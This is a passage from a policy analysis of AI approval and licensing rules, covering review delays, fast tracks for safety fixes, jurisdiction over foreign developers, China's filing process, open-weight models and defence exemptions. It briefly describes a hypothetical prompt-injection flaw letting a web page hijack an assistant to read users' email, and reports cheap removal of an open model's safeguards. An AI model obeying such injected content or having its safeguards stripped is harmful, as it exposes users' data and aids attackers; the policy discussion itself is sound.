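Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. If he is right, the proposal would be a poor way to raise rivals' costs. The investor David Sacks drew the opposite conclusion about a bill Anthropic drafted with the same threshold. He said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Both could be right, because a threshold that mostly affects Anthropic this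 year may affect many startups in three years.

Other measures of size leave different gaps. Guha and colleagues criticise a bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would license only companies with large user bases, and point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. Any fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. A company that could avoid a 60-day wait by training with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶ would probably do so.

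A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger best, but somebody has to test the model to find out whether it crosses the threshold. A regulator could give every new model a short screening test and fully review only those that score above some mark. Fewer capable models would escape the rule, but small developers would again have to wait for the regulator to test their models.

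### Late benefits and late corrections

A rule that treats every developer equally still delays them all. If a medical model would save 100 lives a month, a two-month review leads to 200 deaths that the model would have prevented. The review might still be worth doing. If it has a 10% chance of catching a flaw that would have killed 3,000 people, it saves 300 lives on average, but at 5% it saves only 150.

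Approval rules do have benefits in medicine. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared medical devices under US and European rules and found patterns consistent with the stricter US testing giving buyers valuable information about quality, but also raising entry costs and delaying devices' arrival on the market.

Delay can also make development less profitable for everyone. Medical device patents in Europe run from the date of filing, so a longer assessment leaves less time to sell the device under patent protection. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes an economic model in which three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%.

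AI developers wouldn't necessarily lose revenue in the same way. A model earns the most before a better one replaces it, and a release gate delays the replacement too. If every review takes 60 days, each model is released 60 days late but has just as long before a better one replaces it.

A development gate is worse because its delays add up. If a developer needs each new model to help build the next and must wait 60 days before using it internally, the fourth model reaches customers 240 days late.

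When a fix has to wait for approval, people keep using a product that its maker knows to be faulty. This is a different problem from a delay to a new model, which leaves people using an old one that is at least familiar.

Suppose a flaw lets a malicious web page take control of an AI assistant and read its user's email, and attackers use it against 1,000 people a day. If the developer writes a fix overnight but the review takes 20 days, attackers read the email of another 20,000 people during the review. If approval involves a fixed fee or a lot of paperwork, the developer may also save up its fixes and submit them once a month, which adds about 15 days to the average wait.

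The review is still worth the wait if the fix is likely enough to introduce a worse flaw. Let *h* be the daily harm from the old flaw and *d* the length of the review in days. Let *p* be the chance that the fix contains a new flaw the review would catch, and *H* the harm that new flaw would do before somebody withdrew the fix. Waiting is worthwhile only if

*p* × *H* > *h* × *d*.

With a 20-day review and a 2% chance of a new flaw, *H* has to be more than 1,000 times *h*, so the new flaw would have to do as much damage as the old one does in almost three years. A developer that watches its product closely could withdraw a bad fix within days, so most fixes fail this test. A few would pass, such as a change to the safeguards that stop a model helping with biological weapons, where one mistake could be catastrophic. Switching the assistant off during the review would protect people, but everybody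 who relies on it would lose it for 20 days.

### Faster routes for corrections

The simplest remedy is a fast track that gives the regulator perhaps 48 hours to review urgent fixes. A more generous version would let the developer install the fix at once, provided it notified the regulator the same day and reversed the change if told to. Either version must define a fix, because a company in a hurry will be tempted to describe a more capable model as a security update. The rule could limit the fast track to changes that restrict what the model does or that alter only the filters around it.

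A fast track also takes reviewers' time away from other work. If urgent fixes take a third of a team's time, its 30-day reviews of new models become 45-day reviews. Pressing the same reviewers to work faster could make reviews less rigorous. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review time was 2.8 years for standard and priority drug applications from 1986 to 1992, and had fallen to 10.1 months for standard applications by 2018. Researchers found that some of the reduction may have come from accepting weaker evidence.

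Another option is to approve some changes in advance. In 2023 the FDA was exploring this for medical devices that use AI, through what it called Predetermined Change Control Plans. In its first application, the manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make, and the original approval covers them. As Guha and colleagues describe the proposal, it would allow limited updates over time, but a manufacturer would have to apply again to adapt a device to a new setting or a new group of patients.

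An AI developer could propose a similar plan for its safety filters. It might get permission to retrain a filter on newly discovered attacks, provided that the new version passes every test the old one passed and doesn't refuse many more harmless requests. The developer could then release the fix for the email flaw the morning after its engineers wrote it, without new approval.

Guha and colleagues doubt that the FDA's approach would transfer easily to frontier models. A device that reads X-rays does one job, so its maker can predict most of the changes it will need. The maker of a general-purpose model can't list every flaw users will find, and the surprising ones are often the most urgent. A plan agreed in advance would cover routine repairs, but the regulator would still need a fast track for the rest.

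## Which foreign companies would a national rule leave unbound?

A law can bind a foreign company only through a *jurisdictional hook*, a connection to the country that brings the company under the law. Four hooks could work for AI developers, alone or in combination: where a company is based, where it trains its models, where it sells them, and whose computers it uses.

### The four hooks

A government can most easily enforce its rules against companies based on its own territory, because it can fine them, inspect their offices and prosecute their executives. A US rule that applied only to companies based in the United States would bind OpenAI wherever it sold its models, but it wouldn't bind the Chinese developer DeepSeek, even for sales in the United States.

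A rule about training would bind any company, American or foreign, that trained a model in an American data centre. It would not bind a Chinese company that trained at home or an American one that moved its training abroad.

A rule about sales treats every seller in a market alike. A Chinese company that wants American customers has to wait for approval just as an American one does. But the rule doesn't apply to the company's sales in Brazil or to what its engineers do with the model in Shanghai.

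American companies supply many of the chips and cloud services that developers in other countries use for training. The US government could allow those supplies only to developers that accept its approval rule. This condition can apply to developers in any country, but it is hard to enforce once the chips have been delivered, and it doesn't work against a company that trains on Chinese chips.

For a Chinese company that trains its models in China, a US rule would work out as follows:

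| Hook | Bound when it sells in the United States? | Bound when it sells in Brazil? | Bound when it uses the model only at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is based | No | No | No |
| Where it trains | No | No | No |
| Where it sells | Yes | No | No |
| Whose computers it uses | Only if it uses American chips or cloud services | Only if it uses American chips or cloud services | Only if it uses American chips or cloud services |

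A "no" in the Brazil column means a disadvantage for American companies only if the rule also covers their exports. An American developer would then have to wait, say, 60 days before selling to a Brazilian bank, while its Chinese rival could sell at once. If the rule covers only sales in the United States, both companies can sell in Brazil without approval.

So a rule on domestic sales comes closest to giving no seller a disadvantage. It also protects the public least, because criminals could use a model released only in Brazil to attack an American hospital. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, argues more broadly in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that restraining developers inside the United States is not enough, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

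### What the American bills cover

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bases its coverage mainly on commerce. It defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained or started to train a frontier model. The model must be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". These definitions don't depend on nationality, so a Chinese company that sells a large enough model to Americans is covered.

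"Foreign commerce" in American law ordinarily means trade between the United States and other countries. The FRONTIER Act would therefore cover American exports to Brazil but not Chinese exports there. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended an American model for four and a half months, Brazilian customers could buy a Chinese one in the meantime.

The bill's size thresholds could widen the gap. A developer counts as "large" if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Large developers must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. But the bill counts only spending "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". If a Chinese company spent $500 million on American chips and $11.5 billion on Chinese chips, electricity and salaries, the bill, on a literal reading, would count only the $500 million. The company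 would escape both duties even if it sold its model in New York. An American company with the same $12 billion budget would meet the $10 billion spending threshold for the top tier. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and they could fix it by counting worldwide spending.

The computing threshold is another way out. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its Kimi K2 model of July 2025 on 15.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using 32 billion of the model's parameters for each one. The usual estimate of training computation is six times the product of those two numbers:

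6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about 3% of the bill's threshold of 10²⁶. Newer Chinese models may well use more. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it, so if developers keep finding ways to train with less compute, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

An older bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), covered a model above 10²⁶ operations only if the model "is accessible to users in the United States". It defined a developer as any "person" who made such a model and a person as "an individual or entity", so a Chinese company that made one counted as a developer. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the bill in December 2024, and it died without becoming law.

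The bill came close to requiring government approval before release. According to the text archived by AGORA (2024), a database of AI legislation, a developer had to test its model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit the release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison, and other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

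The bill covered only models that American users could access, so an American company and a Chinese one could both have released a model in Brazil without a review, provided they kept Americans out. That treats both companies equally, but it's an odd result for a bill about national security. A lawyer could also argue that the bill never covered unreleased models, since nobody can access them yet. That reading would have defeated the purpose of the review, which was to check models before release.

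The 2024 bill would also have reached foreign companies through the computing they buy, but only to gather information. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud services would have had to record each foreign customer's name, owners and place of use, and report customers who might threaten national security. A Chinese company's American subsidiary wouldn't have counted as foreign, because the bill treated any entity organised under US law as a US person. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2026), introduced in April, also focuses on supply, specifically exports to "Covered High-Risk Actors".

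The MONITOR Act's effect on foreign companies depends on what counts as a release. If offering a model online to Americans counts, a Chinese company has to get approval or leave the American market. It might well leave rather than hand an unreleased model to evaluators that the US government has approved.

The SAFE AI Act would probably leave the widest gap of the three current bills. The US government can require a company in San Francisco to admit its evaluators, but it would need the Chinese government's permission to send them into a company in Hangzhou. The bill's emergency power and the civil penalties that the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs has promised would have little effect on a company that has no American assets and uses its model only in its own country.

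American officials could still test a foreign model that is on sale, since anyone can buy access. In June, Roll Call (2026) described a bill that would have CAISI evaluate both American and foreign systems. The government would learn from such tests how dangerous a rival's model is, but the rival wouldn't have to wait for approval before releasing it.

### The European Union

European rules may still bind a Chinese company that American rules don't. The EU's AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". It also covers a foreign AI system "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A Brazilian firm that uses a Chinese-built system to screen job applicants for a French client could therefore fall under the Act even if it has no office in Europe.

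A foreign developer of a general-purpose model must normally appoint a representative in the EU. If it trained the model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The estimate above puts Kimi K2 below even this lower threshold, though the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of what it can do.

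These duties are not an approval rule, because a developer can start selling without the Commission's consent. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model afterwards, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties cost American and Chinese sellers about the same in Europe, but they don't delay a Chinese company's sales in Brazil. The Act also largely doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for internal work.

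A foreign company might deny that a national rule applies to it, as DeepSeek did when Italy's data protection authority asked in January 2025 how it handled Italians' personal data under the GDPR. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority rejected this and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. By then, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. So Italy could make it harder for a Chinese company to get customers there, but it couldn't control what the company did in China.

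Few other countries are ready to regulate the foreign companies that a national rule doesn't cover. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling how companies deploy AI. Many third-country markets will probably have no approval rule of their own for some time.

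### China's approval process

Chinese developers already need approval at home. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including those from abroad, and the authorities can have foreign services blocked if they don't comply. Services that could influence public opinion, which in practice means most chatbots, need a security assessment and a registration. Officials call the procedure "filing", but a developer can't lawfully open such a chatbot to the public until the filing goes through.

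The procedure has four main steps:

1. **The developer tests its own model.** It can also hire an outside tester. A technical standard from 2024, which became a national standard the following year, tells it what to test.
2. **It applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China**, the country's internet regulator. The application includes the test report, the test questions, a list of blocked keywords and the rules that staff followed when labelling training data.
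3. **The provincial office checks the documents and tries out the model.** It can send the developer away to make changes.
4. **The national regulator reviews the application.** If satisfied, it registers the service and publishes its name.

A company that merely builds an app on somebody else's registered model usually needs only a simpler provincial registration.

The 2024 standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern what it calls core socialist values, and these include inciting the overthrow of the state and promoting terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights (such as privacy) and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

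The developer must draw at least 1,000 test questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of another set of at least 500 questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a third set of harmless questions, so a developer can't pass by building a chatbot that avoids every question about China. The developer also checks samples of its training data, and may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.

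The Measures set no deadline for the whole process. Baidu, the search company, showed its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to the public five and a half months later, on August 31. Baidu spent part of that time waiting for the rules themselves. By 2024 the procedure was routine but still slow. The *Financial Times* reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* that one Hangzhou company spent months on the process, failing the first time for reasons it didn't fully understand and passing the second. Even so, the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

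The tests leave out most of what worries American legislators. The standard sets no pass mark for a model's ability to help design a biological weapon, break into a company's network or evade its developer's control. A Chinese government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is voluntary. The Measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore use a new model for its own research, or sell it only abroad, without going through this process.

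China may tighten these rules. Its economic planning agency said on November 3, 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could cover training and internal use, which the Measures leave out. But the announcement isn't a law, and the State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it from the 2025 plan.

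### Do the American and Chinese rules cancel out?

One could argue that American companies have little to fear from an approval rule because Chinese companies have to wait as well. This argument doesn't depend on what each government tests for, since a 90-day wait delays a developer equally whether officials are asking its chatbot about Tiananmen Square or testing it for help with bioweapons.

But it does matter where each company waits. Suppose a US release gate takes 60 days and covers American exports as well as all sales in the United States, while the Chinese process takes 90 days. The American company doesn't sell in China, as OpenAI and Anthropic don't. Each company then waits as follows:

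| | American company | Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Selling in the United States | 60 days | 60 days |
| Selling in Brazil | 60 days | 0 days |
| Selling to the public in China | Doesn't sell there | 90 days |
| Using the model in-house | 0 days | 0 days |

The Chinese company's wait is the longest in the table, but it applies only in a market where the American company has no customers to gain. In Brazil, where the two compete, the American company is 60 days behind. If the US rule were a development gate, the American company would also have to wait 60 days to use its own model in-house, while the Chinese company could still use its own immediately.

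China's approval process could help American companies indirectly by delaying the sales that fund a Chinese developer's next model. The effect is probably small, because the developer's older, registered models keep earning money. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones since the Measures took effect. That suggests a country can require approval for public chatbots without ruining its AI industry, but it's weak evidence about requiring approval to develop a model, which China has never done.

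The two rules don't substitute for each other on safety either. An American regulator would learn almost nothing about whether a chatbot can carry out a cyberattack from a Chinese certificate that the chatbot avoids forbidden political topics. American approval wouldn't satisfy the Chinese regulator, so a company selling in both countries would need to pass both reviews.

The rules would come much closer to offsetting each other if both governments tested for the same dangers at the same stage, including before internal use. Qiao and colleagues recommend something similar: tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with evidence that different countries can compare. Contributors to their report came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, among others, so people at some of the companies that such a rule would bind have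 at least seen the idea. But the report doesn't represent any company's or government's position, and comparable tests would make a Chinese developer wait only if Beijing required it to pass them.

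## Can an approval rule bind open-weight models?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer may have no customers, so a rule about sales might not cover the model. A regulator can review the model before the developer publishes it, but can do much less afterwards.

### What changes once the weights are public

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can repair it or switch it off for everyone at once. If it publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them has a copy that works without the company.

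An order suspending an open-weight model wouldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded, and downloading doesn't take long. Amazon released its first open-weight language model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. TrustList's *Ergo* gives the size of the smallest version as 626 gigabytes, which takes about 84 minutes to download at one gigabit per second. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give an auditor 72 hours to report a dangerous model, enough time for one person to download the smallest Ergo about 50 times.

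Copies are also hard to trace. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) point out that a user can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A website that hosts models could use digital fingerprints to find exact copies of a banned file, but changing one parameter changes the fingerprint. The host would then have to test how each suspicious model behaves.

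The version of an open-weight model that a regulator approves may not be the one people use. The House report describes an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu that refused roughly 95% of harmful requests. After modifications costing an estimated $4,400, it refused between 3% and 6%. A reviewer should therefore test an open-weight model with its safeguards stripped out, which makes approval harder to get. The same model might pass if the developer kept it on its own servers.

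One compromise would be to let the developer offer the model through its own service for, say, 60 days, and then publish the weights only if nothing serious went wrong. Only customers who wanted to run the model on their own machines would have to wait.

### Whom a regulator could act against

A regulator that can't reach the developer might still reach the websites that host the weights, the cloud companies that run them, or the businesses that use them. Each option leaves something out:

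| Regulator acts against | What it can order | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Wait for approval before publishing | Foreign developers, anonymous uploaders, copies people already have |
| Host | Take the files down | Foreign hosts, private copies, renamed versions |
| Cloud provider | Refuse to run the model | Foreign clouds, users with their own computers |
| Business user | Stop using the model | Businesses abroad, criminals |

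An approval rule is easiest to enforce against a domestic company. The US government could require Amazon to wait for approval before publishing Ergo and fine it if it didn't. Amazon also sells access to Ergo through its cloud service, so the government could stop those sales later.

But Ergo's closest competitor, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo completed 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a public coding test, while Kimi completed 77.9%. On Amazon's private software test, Ergo scored 65.4% and Kimi 58.6%. If Amazon had needed to wait another 60 days, customers who wanted a model to run themselves could have chosen Kimi in the meantime. An approval rule may therefore put an American company that publishes weights at a greater disadvantage than one whose main competitors are other American companies.

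A foreign company can ignore an American approval rule when it uploads weights from its own country. The Commerce Department has put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the company, but that doesn't stop Americans from downloading Zhipu's models. The US government could order American hosts to remove the files and American cloud providers not to run them. The order to cloud providers would matter more for the largest models, because few businesses own a machine with the 626 gigabytes of fast memory needed to load a model like Ergo, while smaller models can run on a laptop.

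The foreign company's own government could also restrict it. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. In a speech later that month, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also stressed security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance openness with control. If it did restrict exports, American developers would face less competition from new Chinese models, but people could keep using the ones they had already downloaded.

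A regulator may have no company to fine when volunteers build a model. More than 1,000 researchers took part in BigScience, which released the BLOOM model in 2022. They trained it on a French public supercomputer, so a regulator could at least have gone to the supplier of the computing. If a project spread its training over hundreds of privately owned machines, there would be no single supplier, and the regulator would have to find whoever uploaded the model.

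For now, volunteers are a small part of the competitive problem. Volunteers trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on about 366 billion tokens. By the usual estimate, this took 4 × 10²³ operations, less than half a percent of the 10²⁶ threshold in several American bills. Volunteers also have few sales to lose by waiting for approval. The two strongest open-weight models in Amazon's comparison come from companies.

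### How the legal texts treat open release

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a system as providing access to it outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". It also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use as a developer, so a business that downloaded a large enough model and retrained it could need to comply.

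The bill requires less than Nextgov's description suggested. A developer must take part in the Department of Energy's testing programme and hand over code, weights and training data on request, but the bill doesn't set a standard the model has to meet. A developer that deploys a system without complying would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. It isn't clear how many days of violation an open release would count as. On one reading, a company could publish its weights on Monday and stop the fine by joining the programme on Tuesday, although the weights would still be in circulation.

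The bill probably wouldn't cover Ergo anyway, because it applies only to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ergo uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token. By the same estimate as before, Amazon would have had to train it on about 300 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, roughly 20 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2. The estimate leaves out later training, such as practice on automatically scored tasks, but that training would have to use an enormous amount of computation to make up the difference.

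The EU's AI Act gives open-weight developers a partial exemption. Under Article 53, a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It also doesn't need a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Ergo would reach that level if it were trained on about 30 trillion tokens, only twice as many as Kimi K2, so it could well lose the exemption. The most capable open-weight models therefore have the same duties as closed ones.

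The Commission explained who bears these duties in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025):

- **Uploading counts as putting a model on the market**, even if the download is free. The developer that uploads the model is responsible, and the website hosting it is not.
- **A group project's coordinator is usually responsible**, though sometimes the group itself is. The Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so a hobby project might argue that it isn't covered at all.
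- **A business user can inherit the duties.** If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, that company becomes the responsible provider.
- **Restrictive licences lose the exemption.** A licence doesn't count as open source if it bans commercial use or makes large users get a separate licence. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House report.

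Someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's abilities, generality or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission (2025) asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

That test would miss cheap modifications that remove safeguards. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. For $4,400, a user gets about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a thousandth of the threshold of a third of 10²⁵. Because the computing test is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that removing the safeguards had changed the systemic risk, but it would first have to find the person who removed them.

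The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and its spokesman said in September that they included recalling a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For an open-weight model, a recall could make the developer take down its files and stop supplying the model in Europe, but it couldn't delete copies that other people had already downloaded.

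### American businesses and Chinese models

The House report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, came out on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation led by the Republican chairs of the two committees. It warns of a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose equipment American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

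According to the report, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading website for open models over the preceding year. In a recent ranking, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Ergo came out eleven days after the report and may rank higher.

Besides Anysphere, the report examines two companies that use Chinese models, Airbnb and DoorDash. According to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

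Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so a US rule that applied only to foreign developers' sales to Americans might not cover any of this use.

DoorDash's answers also help show how much business an American developer might lose while waiting for approval. The company estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could replace most of the others almost immediately. So a customer that chose Kimi during a 60-day review of Ergo might return the day Amazon got its approval, or six months later if it had built a whole system around Kimi. These are one company's estimates, but they suggest most of the losses from a short wait would be temporary.

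The report makes 12 recommendations. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, the main ones include building American open-weight models, having companies list the AI models inside their products, and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley (2026), *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The contract ban would allow narrow waivers.

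In late July, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built with its models, according to the Associated Press story *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). The committees' proposal would extend this ban to other Chinese developers and to contractors.

These bans apply to users. Unlike an approval rule, they require a waiver even for a Chinese model that has passed every safety test. But they could make an approval rule easier for American developers to accept. If a power company can't use Kimi for a sensitive task, Amazon doesn't lose that customer to Kimi while waiting for approval.

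Most of the market would stay open to Chinese models, however. Airbnb could keep using Qwen to answer its guests unless its support work fell under one of the bans. Banning all American businesses from using Chinese models would prevent this, but it would shift the disadvantage from American developers to their customers, some of whom would have to pay more for AI while their foreign competitors kept using the cheap models.

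Neither kind of ban would affect sales abroad. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) describes European companies, including Siemens, moving towards Chinese models. Siemens is integrating Qwen into its industrial software. One reason for the shift was that American export controls abruptly cut off access to a leading Anthropic model in June. European customers therefore already have a reason to look elsewhere, which makes waiting for American approval riskier for American developers.

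The bans would do little about crime. According to the House report, an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October. No American rule about contractors would have affected that attacker.

### Can licensing stop capable models from spreading?

Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that an approval rule can't bind open-weight models, at least not for long. They were responding to proposals to let only licensed companies build the most advanced models.

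People with bad intentions can ignore a licensing rule, so a government would need to look for large training runs in data centres. But the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. The government would therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller runs, in more and more countries. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time".

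Their example was Falcon, then one of the best open models. Its developer used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At $1.44 per chip-hour, the lowest rental price they found, that would cost roughly $800,000.

The delay licensing provides depends on how fast training costs fall. The image classifier's training cost fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would take about eight and a half years to fall to $1 million. If costs fell threefold each year, it would take just over four.

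Kapoor and Narayanan also thought licensing could make AI more dangerous by leaving a few companies in control. If thousands of apps depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. They preferred to have universities, companies and nonprofits build and examine advanced models openly.

The main reply is that only a handful of companies have the resources to train the most capable models. If new dangers appear first in those models, a regulator doesn't have to find everyone who can copy older ones. Kapoor and Narayanan partly conceded this, writing that licensing only the most powerful models was perhaps more feasible.

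Some evidence supports this reply. In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on China found that China still couldn't make frontier AI chips at the scale it wanted and depended partly on foreign cloud computing. Closed models are also well ahead on some tasks. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5%, the best of the open-weight models, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%.

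But although scarce chips limit who can train a model, they don't limit who can copy it once its developer publishes the weights. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. For that one ability, keeping the American model off the market gained months, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan had allowed for a delay of years.

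They were right that an American licence couldn't stop the spread, but the main reason is that many of the most important developers are under the Chinese government's authority, not the US government's. They had stressed that countless small groups would suddenly be able to afford to train a frontier model, but Zhipu is a large company, and the developers that matter most are few enough for a government to monitor. The House report describes state support for leading Chinese developers, and cites a US government assessment that six of them had trained their models on answers harvested from American models.

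## Would government programmes and companies' in-house systems be bound?

A government that requires every company to get approval may still exempt its own military and intelligence agencies. If approval is required only before release, the rules also don't cover models that a company keeps for its own staff. Both gaps would remain even if the government could enforce its rules on every developer on its territory.

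### European exemptions for defence and national security

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This holds "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities" (*Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), so a private contractor working for an army is as exempt as the army itself. The Act's *Recital 24* justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law already governs defence.

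The Act exempts a contractor's system only when its purpose is exclusively military. Suppose a French company builds a system that finds vehicles in drone footage. The company has no duties under the Act if it sells the system only to the army. If it also sells the system to insurers, the exemption doesn't cover those sales.

Sales to a police force are harder to classify. The Act exempts national security but not public security, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that the two are difficult to separate. Software for tracking suspected terrorists could fit either description, and a government that wants to avoid the Act has a reason to call it national security. The article also argues that earlier case law and other laws may narrow the exemption.

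This exemption gives contractors little head start today, because the Act seldom makes anyone wait. It would matter more if a legislature copied the wording into an approval rule. Suppose companies X and Y finish comparable models on the same day, and each must wait 60 days to sell to the public. X also has a defence contract, so soldiers start using its exempt military version immediately and report its faults. When both commercial versions go on sale on day 60, X has had two months of user feedback and Y has had none.

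The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has similar exemptions in its AI convention. Under the text opened for signature (Council of Europe, 2024), a country "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security, though those activities must still respect international law. The convention excludes defence entirely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

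The European Commission (2025), in its proposal for an EU decision on the convention, traced the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's founding Statute. The national security exemption again covers contractors. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls it a blanket exemption and notes that the official explanatory report applies it to any type of entity. The convention doesn't require approval, but a treaty that did would probably face the same demands for exemptions.

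### What the American bills cover

Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three leading bills describes duties for companies but none for defence or intelligence agencies. The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers only developers engaged in commerce, so it would probably leave out an intelligence agency that trained a model for its own analysts. It would probably cover a company that sold the agency a model, unless another provision exempted the sale.

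Read literally, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's broad definition of deployment includes delivering a model to the Pentagon. These American bills might therefore bind contractors more tightly than the European texts do, but still not cover a model that an agency built for itself.

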